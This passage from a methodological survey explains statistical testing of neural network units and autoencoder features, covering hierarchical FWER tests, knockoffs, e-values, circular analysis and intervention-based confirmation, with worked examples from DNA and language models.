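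Most of the selected units in the first layer are specific to one cell type, while those in layers 2 to 4 are often shared by related types. The researchers extracted the pattern that each selected unit detects and matched it to a database of motifs that known regulatory proteins bind. Several matches agree with known biology. For example, one first-layer unit linked to endoderm matches the GATA2 motif, and one linked to the epidermis matches the TP73 motif.

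The network never received motif information, so the agreement independently supports the selection. A comparison group would make that support stronger. The matching program reports the best of 1,019 motifs for each pattern, and the paper gives no results for the 240 units that CUTTIE didn't select. If their patterns matched known motifs equally well, the matches would be evidence for the network's overall quality more than for the selection.

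The choice of data also weakens the error guarantee. The inputs came from two chromosomes that the researchers had left out of training but had used to decide which version of the network to keep, so they are not fully independent of the network. The researchers chose the 18,000 stretches by their measured responses, taking the 1,500 most specific to each cell type. The conclusions therefore apply to highly specific DNA, and a unit might contribute nothing on ordinary stretches. The tests also assume independent inputs, but stretches from the same region of a chromosome may have related responses.

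### Using CUTTIE on other networks

The researchers have tried CUTTIE only on DNA models, although it could be applied to any fixed network with unit scores and a target. As with the earlier tests, a rejection applies to one trained network and one distribution of inputs. A failure to reject is even weaker evidence of absence than usual, because it has more possible causes. The cluster may lack information, duplicate information elsewhere in the layer, have a link that the covariance measure can't detect, or lie below a larger cluster that narrowly missed rejection.

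Duplication could cause more trouble in language models. The tree groups units that are correlated in pairs, but a neuron's activation may be predictable from a combination of hundreds of others, each only weakly correlated with it. Small clusters would then add little information beyond what the rest of the layer provides, and CUTTIE would stop at clusters too large to interpret.

The computation also grows quickly. A balanced tree over 4,096 neurons has 12 levels below the root. If every cluster passed, CUTTIE would regress each neuron on those outside its cluster 12 times, for a total of about 49,000 regressions with between 2,048 and 4,095 predictors each. In practice it would stop early on many branches, but the p-values depend on these regressions, so a researcher would still need enough independent texts to fit them accurately.

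CUTTIE controls only the FWER, and its paper leaves FDR control to future work. Mandozzi and Bühlmann wrote in 2013 that extending their own hierarchical method to the FDR seemed very challenging. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features, control the FDR in conditional tests without a tree.

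## Controlling false discoveries with synthetic copies of features

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no link of its own to the label. A researcher who adds a knockoff for every feature can see how often a useless feature looks useful, and can use this to estimate how many of her findings are false without computing p-values.

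The first version, in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), worked only for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removed both restrictions. It allows any relationship between features and label, but the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the features.

### From copies to a list

The method has four steps:

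1. Generate a copy of every feature without using the labels. If the researcher swaps any set of features with their copies, the joint distribution of all features and copies must stay the same.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and copies together, such as a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. For each feature j, compute W_j = |b_j| − |c_j|, where b_j is the feature's weight and c_j is the weight of its copy.
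4. Select the features whose W is at or above a threshold τ.

In the earlier example, neuron B responds to exclamation marks and correlates with the label only through neuron A, which responds to positive reviews. B's copy has the same correlation with A as B does, so it also has the same correlation with the label. Once A is in the model, neither B nor its copy helps predict the label, and either could get the larger weight by chance.

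This holds for every null feature, meaning one that carries no information about the label beyond what the other features carry. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the W values, the signs of the null ones are independent coin flips. So about as many null features have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t. The researcher doesn't know which features are null, but she can estimate the number of false discoveries among those with W ≥ t by counting all features with W ≤ −t. If some informative features also have W ≤ −t, the estimate is too high, which makes the procedure more cautious.

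The threshold, called knockoff+, is the smallest t above zero for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target FDR. With the added 1, the FDR is at most q for any number of inputs. Suppose the largest W values in a made-up layer, in order of size, are 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.1, 1.9, −1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and −0.7, and the target is 0.2.

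| t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

If the ratio stays above 0.2 for all smaller values, the threshold is 0.9 and the researcher selects ten features.

Even with no negative values, the ratio is 1 divided by the length of the list, so at a target of 0.1, knockoff+ selects at least ten features or none. If only six features in a layer carry information about sentiment, knockoff+ can't select just those six, however strong they are.

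### Making the copies

Exact duplicates of the features would satisfy the swap condition, but they would make every W zero. Useful copies therefore differ from their originals as much as the condition allows.

If the features jointly follow a normal distribution, there is a formula for the copies. Each copy has the same covariance with every other feature as its original has, but its covariance with the original is the original's variance minus an amount s. The simplest construction scales all features to a variance of 1 and sets s for every feature to twice the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, or to 1 if that is smaller. If two features in the layer have a correlation of 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.01, so s is at most 0.02 and every feature in the layer has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its copy. One redundant pair can therefore remove most of the test's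 power across the whole layer. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power when there are many features, and they propose choosing a separate s for each feature by numerical optimisation.

### The 129 sentiment features in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar used the simple construction on the autoencoder features of layer 3 of Pythia-70M (the fourth layer, counting from zero). He fitted a penalised logistic regression to his 4,096 film-review sentences, with 1,024 columns for the 512 features he had kept and their copies. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed.

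For a list of 129, the rule allows at most 11 features with a W of −0.158 or less, because (11 + 1)/129 is 0.093 and (12 + 1)/129 is just over 0.1. The rule uses the lowest qualifying threshold, so the number must have been exactly 11, barring ties.

The false share of this one list can exceed the target of 0.1, and coin flips give a rough idea of how far. Heads stand for false features on the list and tails for large negative values. The rule stopped just before the twelfth large negative value. A fair coin gives 12 heads on average before the twelfth tail, but about one time in 18 it gives 21 or more. That many false features would be at least 16% of the list.

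Enkhbayar's figures also count against his description of the 383 unselected features as noise. If they were all null and the copies were valid, their average W would be zero or slightly negative, because the selection removed all the large positive values and left the large negative ones. The reported average is 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Either some of the unselected features carry information about sentiment, or the copies are flawed and score lower than their originals too often. Flawed copies would also cast doubt on the 129 selected features.

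He interprets the features with the most negative W values as misleading patterns that the method correctly rejected. But half of all null features get a negative W by chance. With a new set of copies, many of these features could have positive W values.

Two other pieces of evidence in the paper are weaker than they look:

- The selected features have a much higher average W than the others, with a standardised difference of 1.79. But Enkhbayar selected them for their high W. If all 512 values were bell-curve noise, picking the top quarter would give a standardised difference of about 2.7.
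- The accuracy of 77.4% is on the training sentences. In one place, Enkhbayar attributes it to a model with only the selected features, and in another to the model with all 1,024 columns. A linear model without a penalty, fitted to random labels with 1,024 unrelated columns, would get about 72% of 4,096 training labels right. With 129 unrelated columns it would get about 57%, so the figure is reasonable evidence of sentiment information only if it belongs to the smaller model.

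The paper also claims to be the first to apply knockoffs to interpretability. But *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) had already used them to select the learned concepts that matter for an image classifier's predictions, while controlling the FDR.

### Normal copies of sparse features

Enkhbayar writes that his guarantee does not assume normality. This is true of the general method but not of his copies, which he generates with the formula for normally distributed features. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) states that FDR control relies entirely on knowing the exact distribution of the features and generating copies that satisfy the swap condition.

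Autoencoder features are far from normally distributed, since they are never negative and are usually zero. The feature with the third-highest W in Enkhbayar's list is active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its copy includes normally distributed noise, so the copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Anyone could tell the two columns apart without seeing a label, so the swap condition fails.

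It is uncertain how much this raises the FDR. Candès and colleagues tested the method with increasingly inaccurate covariance estimates. The FDR never exceeded its target of 10%, and the method lost only about 20% of its power even when the relative error was almost 100%. The FDR also stayed under control when they generated approximate copies of real genetic data, in which every value is 0, 1 or 2. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to a commentary on knockoffs in genetics, describes knockoffs as typically quite robust, but notes that normally distributed copies of genetic data have no rigorous guarantee. The theoretical result for such copies in *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) covers features that are themselves normally distributed but have an unknown covariance.

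Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, show that false discovery control can fail even in very simple settings if the model of the features is too crude. They instead generate copies from a mixture of normal distributions. A mixture could represent a feature's active and inactive states, but 512 features have far too many combinations of states for a mixture to include a component for each.

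A researcher can test this on her own features, much as Candès and colleagues did with the genetic data. She keeps the real activations, picks 50 features, and generates artificial labels that depend only on those 50. She runs the whole procedure and calculates the share of selected features that are not among the 50. If that share, averaged over many sets of artificial labels, is well above 0.1, her synthetic copies are not good enough. Enkhbayar does not report doing this check.

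She can also estimate the distribution of the features from unlabelled text, because making the copies doesn't require labels. Candès and colleagues recommend knockoffs particularly when unlabelled data is plentiful, as it nearly always is for a language model. Enkhbayar cut the number of features to 512 partly because he estimated their covariance from the same 4,096 labelled sentences. With activations from several hundred thousand unlabelled film-review sentences, he could have kept many more features.

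### Why two runs give different lists

The copies are random, so a second run on the same sentences can select different features, or none at all. Suppose 12 features are strongly informative and the target is 0.1. If no null feature has a large negative W, the ratio is 1/12, or 0.083, and the researcher selects all 12. If the copy of one null feature gets a large weight, the ratio becomes 2/12, or 0.17, and the researcher selects nothing unless enough weaker features bring the ratio back down to 0.1. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so his paper doesn't show how many of the 129 features would appear in a second run.

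One remedy is to run the method many times and keep the features that appear in most runs. An earlier derandomised version did this, but it limits the expected number of false findings, not the FDR. *Derandomized knockoffs* (Ren and Barber, 2022) uses e-values to restore the FDR guarantee.

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. The chance that an e-value reaches 1/α under the null is at most α, so a researcher testing at the 0.05 level rejects at 20 or more. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, but the average of several p-values is not generally a p-value.

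The e-value version of BH takes the largest k for which at least k of the m features have e-values of m/(αk) or more, and selects those features. It controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. Ren and Barber show that knockoff+ is a special case in which each selected feature gets the value

e = m / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ)

and every other feature gets zero. In Enkhbayar's study, the selected features would each get 512/12, or 42.7. A list of 129 requires 512/(0.1 × 129), or 39.7, so the same 129 features pass. Strictly, these values meet only a weaker condition, on the sum of the null features' averages, but it is sufficient for the FDR guarantee.

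To derandomise the method, the researcher generates M sets of copies, averages each feature's e-values over the M runs, and applies the e-value version of BH to the averages. Each run needs a stricter target than the final list. If every run resembled Enkhbayar's but only 100 features were selected in all of them, each of those 100 would have an average e-value of 42.7. They would all fail, because a list of 100 requires averages of at least 51.2. If each run instead used a target of 0.05 and selected 100 features with four large negative values, each selected feature would get an e-value of 512/5, or 102.4, in that run. A feature would then need to be selected in only half of the runs to reach 51.2. In Ren and Barber's simulations, setting the target within each run to half the final one worked consistently well.

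The original and derandomised methods were compared on 1,840 HIV samples to find which of 219 candidate mutations were linked to drug resistance. Over 50 runs of the original method, many mutations were selected in some runs but not in others. The derandomised method, which averaged results over 100 sets of synthetic copies in each run, selected nearly every mutation in almost all runs or almost none. It selected fewer mutations on average, and a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that a smaller share of them were false discoveries. In simulations, the derandomised method lost some power when effects were weak.

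Averaging doesn't remove the minimum list length. No e-value can exceed m, so at a target of 0.1 the list must still contain at least ten features. Averaging removes only the randomness of the copies, so if the copies are invalid, averaging over many runs produces a stable list with the same flaw.

### Testing by betting

E-values can also come from a test that processes inputs one at a time. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) used such tests to find which concepts an image classifier's predictions depend on. The classifiers use vision-language models, which represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. The user names a concept, such as "stripes", and the amount of it in an image is measured by the similarity between the concept's vector and the image's vector.

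The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The researcher starts with a wealth of 1, and after input t her wealth is

K_t = K_(t−1) × (1 + v_t × κ_t),

where v_t is the fraction she stakes and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. For a conditional test, she draws a random amount of the concept that is plausible given the image's other concepts. A scoring function, which she has learned from earlier images, then compares the real amount with the random one. If the real amount fits the classifier's prediction better according to this function, she wins. If the null hypothesis is true, the two amounts are interchangeable, so the average payoff is zero and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If she stakes half her wealth each time and always wins the maximum payoff, her wealth grows by a factor of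 1.5 per image and passes 20 on the eighth image.

She can therefore check the result after every image and stop once her wealth is high enough. With an ordinary p-value, adding inputs until the result is significant would inflate the false-positive rate.

Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects. In their experiments, the test detected strong effects faster, but Teneggi and Sulam leave guarantees about rejection times to future work. The result also depends on the scoring function. In simulated data, the conditional test failed to detect an effect of any strength with a linear function, but detected it with a more flexible one.

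To control the FDR over m concepts, the method requires a wealth of m/α for the first finding, m/(2α) for the second, and so on. With 20 concepts at 0.05, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and 133. This is stricter than the e-value version of BH, which would accept two concepts with a wealth of 250 each because a list of two requires only 200 for each. Here neither would pass, because the first finding needs 400.

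On photographs of animals, they tested 20 attributes per species, ten common in the species and ten absent from it. They scored each method by the overlap between its ten highest-ranked attributes and the ten common ones. The marginal test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57, and a simple linear model, included for comparison, 0.53. Ten attributes picked at random would score 0.50 on average, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance. The benchmark is imperfect because it counts absent attributes as wrong answers, and a classifier may well use the absence of stripes to recognise a horse.

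Sampling from the conditional distributions would be a bigger obstacle to testing thousands of autoencoder features in this way than correcting for multiple comparisons would. At an FDR of 0.05, the first of 32,768 features would need a wealth of about 655,000, but wealth grows exponentially, so the steady winner in the example above would need 34 inputs instead of eight. Teneggi and Sulam estimate the conditional distributions directly from the data, which they describe as practical because they test only about 20 concepts.

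### Knockoffs or BH

Both methods control the FDR, but BH needs a valid p-value for every feature, which can be difficult to obtain for conditional tests. Candès and colleagues simulated ordinary logistic regressions with 500 inputs and 200 features. A feature with no effect had a p-value of 0.05 or less in 17% to 19% of simulations. When they applied BH to such p-values in a larger simulation, with 3,000 inputs and 1,000 features, the FDR was above 50% against a target of 10%. Enkhbayar's case is milder, with 4,096 sentences and 512 features, but standard regression p-values would still be risky.

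Candès and colleagues also propose a test that gives valid conditional p-values. It repeatedly redraws one feature from its distribution given the others, refits the model each time, and calculates the p-value with the same formula as a permutation test. BH with these p-values had somewhat more power than knockoffs. However, in a comparison with only 600 features and 400 inputs, the test took about three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours. The covariance test in CUTTIE provides p-values with less computing time, if the regressions it relies on are accurate.

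Knockoffs are therefore a good choice when a researcher wants features that add information beyond the rest of the layer, expects to find dozens of them, and has enough unlabelled text to model the features well. They can also detect features that predict a label only in combination. If a label is positive when exactly one of two independent features is active, and each is active half the time, neither feature correlates with the label and marginal tests miss both. Knockoffs can find them if W comes from a model that captures combinations, such as a random forest, but Enkhbayar's logistic regression would miss them.

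BH on marginal p-values is better for a researcher who wants every feature from which she could read sentiment, including redundant ones. She can get these p-values by shuffling labels, without modelling the features. BH is also better when readers need a separate measure of evidence for each feature, or when she expects fewer than ten findings, because BH can select a single feature.

If the features are highly redundant, neither method can identify which one holds the information. In a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants, Candès and colleagues grouped the correlated variants and tested one representative of each group. They chose the representatives using 20% of the participants' data. The same approach could be used for autoencoder features that fire on nearly the same sentences, but each finding would then refer to a group of features.

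## Confirming selected units on new data and by intervention

If a neuron remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, that is evidence that it has some association with the concept. A researcher may go on to claim that the association has a particular strength, or that switching the neuron off changes the network's behaviour. The way she selected the neuron can distort the evidence for these further claims.

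### Measuring an effect on the inputs that selected it

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, none of them related to sentiment, and a researcher has 100 labelled reviews. By chance, the neurons' correlations with the label will have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the strongest will be about 0.4. She might report that the neuron with the strongest correlation accounts for 15% of the variation in sentiment, when its activations only happened to line up with the labels of those reviews. On 100 new reviews, its correlation has an expected value of zero and will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2.

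Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), use the term circular analysis, or double dipping, for selecting units and measuring them on the same data when the measurement is not independent of the selection. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They do not think all of these papers' main claims are wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted result.

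Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that some studies reported implausibly high correlations, above 0.8, between brain activity and personality scores. Neither measurement is very repeatable, so even a perfect underlying link should give a correlation of at most about 0.74. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of these papers, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the score, then reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data.

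Vul and colleagues also simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. They kept the voxels that correlated with a random score at p < 0.01 and averaged their activity. The average correlated very highly with the score, because averaging cancels the noise that differs between voxels and leaves their shared chance match with it. Averaging the 50 best sentiment neurons into one index would have the same effect.

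Circular analysis can also make a unit look specific to one group or type of input. In one study that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in a brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location for its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. A neuron chosen for its response to English text and then tested on French text could show a similar contrast by chance.

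Splitting the data doesn't help if all of it has already been used for selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all their scans, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier was over 90% accurate at identifying both the type of object people were viewing and the judgement they were making about it. Random numbers gave equivalent results. When the researchers selected voxels without the test scans, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the judgement, and to about 75% for the type of object.

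### What a strict correction does to effect sizes

Correcting for multiple tests does not remove the inflation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, controlling the FWER, then compared A with B in the same data. Although there was no true difference between A and B, the comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations. The corrected comparison of A with D had found the right region, but voxels at its edge were more likely to be included if noise had raised their response to A.

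*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, argues that testing every voxel against a personality score is a valid single step for finding regions with a reliable correlation. This supports the claim that a correlation exists, if the correction for multiple comparisons is sound. It does not make the published correlation a fair estimate of the true one, though Vul and colleagues point out that readers treat it as one.

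Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that the correlations are inflated but mainly blames small samples combined with strict corrections. In the example of the 10,000 neurons, a neuron tested on 100 reviews must have a correlation of about 0.44 to pass Bonferroni at 0.05. If its true correlation is 0.3, it has about a 6% chance of passing, and when it does pass, its observed correlation averages 0.47. With 10,000 reviews, the threshold is below 0.05, so the neuron passes almost every time and its observed correlation is close to 0.3. When an effect is real, researchers who study networks can therefore often solve the problem by collecting more text.

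### Splitting, cross-fitting and conditioning

The simplest remedy is to select units on one part of the data and measure them on the rest. The researcher can use any selection method, including looking through examples by eye, and she has to correct only for the units she selected. However, splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose a feature's effect is four standard errors from zero on the full data, and the other 32,767 features are unrelated to the label. With a Bonferroni correction on the full data, this feature passes about 21% of the time. If she picks the best 50 features on one half of the data and applies Bonferroni to those 50 on the other half, it passes both stages about 12% of the time. The loss of power matters when labels are expensive, but much less when she can label another 10,000 reviews from their star ratings.

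With a single split, the list of selected units also depends on how the data happened to be divided. In cross-fitting, the researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, selects units on four, measures them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. Every input then contributes to the estimate. But the five lists may differ, so the average effect describes the selection rule more than any particular list. The lists also come from overlapping data, which makes standard errors harder to calculate.

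Alternatively, the researcher can use all the data for both selection and testing, and adjust the p-values for the selection. If she examined only neurons more than three standard errors from zero, she should compare each one's score with those of unrelated neurons that also passed three. An unrelated neuron reaches 3 with probability 0.0027 and 3.2 with probability 0.0014, so a neuron at 3.2 has an adjusted p-value of 0.0014/0.0027, or about 0.51. For a neuron at 5, the adjusted p-value is 0.0002. This method discards no data, but it has little power for neurons near the cut-off and requires an exact selection rule. She can't provide one if she chose neurons because their top examples looked interesting.

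A researcher can also avoid the problem by selecting units with a criterion independent of the result, as Enkhbayar did by keeping the most active features without using the labels. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two criteria can look independent when they are not, so new data is safer.

### Halves that share documents or templates

Held-out inputs must be independent of the inputs used for selection. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 sentences, 20 from each of 100 reviews, each labelled with its review's sentiment. None of the 10,000 neurons she tests is related to sentiment, but half of the variation in each neuron's activation is between reviews, because neurons respond to the film, its genre or the reviewer's style. She selects the best neuron on a random half of the sentences and holds out the rest.

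The selected neuron's correlation will be about 0.29 on the first half and about 0.26 on the second, where a naive test would put it eight standard errors from zero. The correlation persists because the neuron responds to something that happens to be more common in this collection's positive reviews, and both halves contain the same reviews. If the researcher had set aside 50 whole reviews, the expected correlation on them would have been zero.

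Prompts written from templates have the same problem. If "The capital of France is" is in one half and "The capital of Spain is" is in the other, a feature that responds to the wording will pass in both. Holding out whole templates tests whether the result extends to new wording, and holding out countries tests whether it extends to new countries. A random split of prompts tests neither, because most templates and countries appear in both halves.

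### From association to intervention

Even a perfectly confirmed association may not show what happens when someone changes the unit. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested how well the evidence used to discover features predicts the effect of intervening on them. They used one autoencoder for each of four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). The prompts covered eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. They measured the log-probability the model assigned to the correct answer, expressed in standard deviations within each task.

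They selected features on 7,063 prompts and examined them on 1,755 others. To select them, they used FDFI, which scores how much a feature helps to predict the output while accounting for correlations between features. Applying BH at 0.05 within each task gave 799 feature-task pairs, 481 of them in Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers removed ten duplicates and split the prompts at random, so the two sets share templates and many names. One of the tasks on capitals, for example, combines 51 countries with 20 templates, and all the two-digit subtraction prompts have the same form. The results therefore apply mainly to new combinations of familiar names, numbers and wording, and might not hold for new countries or templates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical theory assumes independent samples, and suggest treating templates as clusters in future work.

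In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest FDFI score raised this to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit to the activations was a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap but is not evidence of how common it is.

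### Why associations leave the effect open

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic based only on observed activations and outputs can determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose a researcher observes two prompts, with activation vectors x₁ and x₂ and outputs F(x₁) and F(x₂). She then plans to push the activations in a direction v that is perpendicular to the difference between x₁ and x₂. Now imagine a second network whose output is

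F(x) + t × v·(x − x₁),

where t is any number. The added term is zero at both x₁ and x₂, so the two networks give the same outputs on both prompts. Every correlation, p-value and regression computed from these observations is also the same. But a push of size ε along v changes the second network's output by an extra tε, which can be any positive or negative number. The observations therefore fix neither the size nor the sign of the effect. Similarly, a hiker who records her altitude along a path can work out how steep the path is, but not how steeply the ground falls away beside it.

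More prompts cover more directions, so the argument is weaker when a researcher has enough varied data. It was strong in this study, partly because Guo and colleagues chose to analyse prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so each covered at most ten directions, while the activation at a single token has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For the typical selected feature, over 99.9% of the steering edit was outside the directions that the prompts covered.

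The argument also doesn't apply to a researcher who has the network's weights, because she can calculate the slope in any direction. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

α = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇F(H),

where H is the activations on a prompt, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. One backward pass per prompt, the calculation used in training, provides the gradient. To ablate a feature, meaning to set it to zero, the researcher removes its contribution at every token. If the feature has an activation of 4 at one token and the output rises by 0.05 for each unit of activation there, the predicted change is −0.2.

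Activation and slope have to be multiplied for each prompt before averaging. If a second prompt has an activation of 0 and a slope of −0.05, the average slope is zero, which suggests no effect, but the average of the two predictions is −0.1. In the study, the relationship between activation and slope across prompts contributed more to the attribution than their two averages did for 17% to 52% of feature-task pairs, depending on the model.

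### Predicting the effect of removing a feature

For comparison, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe, here a straight-line fit of the output on the layer's activation along the feature's direction at the last token. A probe can fit perfectly and still mispredict the effect of changing the activation. If two parts of the activation always have the same value and the network uses only the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first alone has no effect.

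They then ablated the selected features one at a time and compared the actual change in output with both predictions. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
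| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe got the sign right only 17% to 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. A feature that fires on "Turkey" but not on the last word gets a prediction of zero, because removing it doesn't change the activation that the probe reads. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, the probe almost always made a nonzero prediction, and its sign agreed with the attribution's for 46% to 84% of pairs. On the two Gemma models, this was about as good as guessing. These probes still overstated the size of the effect.

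The gradient predicts the effect of steering less reliably when the steps are large. For very small steps, the attribution matched the real effect almost exactly, but this mostly confirms that the gradient was calculated correctly. For steps as large as a feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the selected pairs. At five times that step, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

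### Choosing which features to change

Ranking selected features by discovery score was little better than chance at identifying the one that steers the output most. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task. For steps of one standard deviation, the selected feature with the highest FDFI score was the most responsive in four combinations, compared with an average of 3.3 expected from random choice. Ranking by attribution identified the most responsive feature in all 28, and in 16 when steps were as large as the maximum activation. This comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers measured the attribution and the response on the same prompts.

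A further comparison used held-out prompts. For each task, the researchers used several rules to choose sets of up to ten features, one set per rule, and ablated all the features in a set together. They chose the attribution set by five-fold cross-fitting to maximise its predicted total effect. The lead in the table is how much more the attribution set changed the output than the other set did, in standard deviations.

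| Rule for the other set | Average lead of the attribution set | 95% interval | Combinations with a lead (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.95 | 0.29 to 2.15 | 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 0.28 to 2.12 | 28 |
| Difference between averages | 0.72 | 0.06 to 1.80 | 24 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 0.37 to 2.30 | 28 |
| FDFI with BH | 0.49 | −0.18 to 1.44 | 23 |

The interval for FDFI includes zero, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average. The lead over the difference between averages is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. Guo and colleagues also designed this analysis after seeing their aggregate results. A rule built to maximise the effect of ablation is expected to beat rules built for other purposes, so the useful result is that the advantage held on new prompts and that correlations and rank tests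 were such poor substitutes. As the researchers note, whether a larger effect is better depends on what the intervention is for.

### Intervention tests need corrections and controls

A researcher who ablates 129 features and reports those that change the output has run 129 more tests, so she needs to correct for multiple comparisons here too. She may also have tried setting features to zero or to their average, and steering them at several strengths. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere*, another comment on Vul and colleagues, points out that researchers inflate effects by selecting stimuli, task settings and measures as well as voxels. If she picks the steering strength with the largest effect, she should measure that effect again on new prompts.

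She also needs to choose her null hypothesis carefully. Removing an active feature nearly always changes the output slightly, so with enough prompts, almost every active feature will have a significant effect. A more informative test is whether the effect is larger than that of comparable features she didn't select. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes the standard version, in which researchers switch off neurons in order of rank and check that performance falls further than it does when they switch off random neurons. The survey cites a 2019 study of translation models in which the top-ranked neurons passed this check by a wide margin.

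Random autoencoder features are a poor control. In the Gemma-2-9B autoencoder, about 32 of 131,072 features are active at a typical token, so a feature picked at random has at most about a 0.24% chance of being active anywhere in a ten-token prompt. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so almost any active feature would beat this control. The control features should come from the same layer as the selected ones and match them in how often and how strongly they fire, so that removing them changes the activations by a similar amount. Guo and colleagues used no random control sets in their comparison, but they divided each effect by the size of the edit, and the attribution sets still beat the correlation, rank-test and probe sets on every model.

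If B matched controls replace the shuffles in the permutation formula, a feature's p-value cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1). With 129 features and a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level, each feature needs at least 2,579 controls, which may be more than the layer can supply. Testing the selected features as one set against 999 matched sets is easier, but the result applies only to the set as a whole. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and editing the parts of a model that carry out a task, includes matched baselines in its case studies, and the parts it finds do not always outperform them.

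Failing such a test doesn't prove that a unit has no role. In the two-node network described earlier, where the output is 1 if either node is 1, switching off one node has no effect when the other is 1.

### When an association is enough

Some uses of a feature don't involve changing the network. An engineer who wants to flag angry messages needs a feature that is active on angry messages and quiet on others, whether or not removing it would change the network's replies. Confirmation on held-out messages is the right test for this, and she doesn't need an intervention. Likewise, an association is enough to show that a neuron is more active on positive reviews, but showing that the network uses the neuron to judge reviews requires an intervention.

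Guo and colleagues agree that discovery scores are useful for finding candidates, and object only to claims about interventions. But a monitor has to work on the messages it will receive in use. The neuron that responds to exclamation marks would detect enthusiastic film reviews fairly well, but fail on a site where people don't use them. The engineer should therefore hold out whole sources as well as whole messages, and check the error rate again when the kind of text changes.

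## When findings repeat across datasets, random seeds and analysts

The easiest way to repeat a finding about a neuron is to test it on held-out reviews. Another team could also run the same network on news articles, retrain it with a different random seed, or analyse the same activations with a different score. A finding can hold in one of these repetitions and fail in another.

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely reason if the finding disappears |
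|---|---|---|
| The inputs, drawn from the same source | Network, kind of text, analysis | It was a chance match, or the test had low power |
| The kind of text | Network, analysis | The association exists only in the original kind of text |
| The network or autoencoder, trained again | Training data, architecture, analysis | The unit depends on the random starting weights |
| The analysis | Network, inputs | The finding depends on the analyst's choices |

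A corrected p-value accounts only for variation in which inputs were sampled. Even a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ on film reviews is therefore no evidence that a finding will hold for news articles or a retrained network.

### How much overlap to expect

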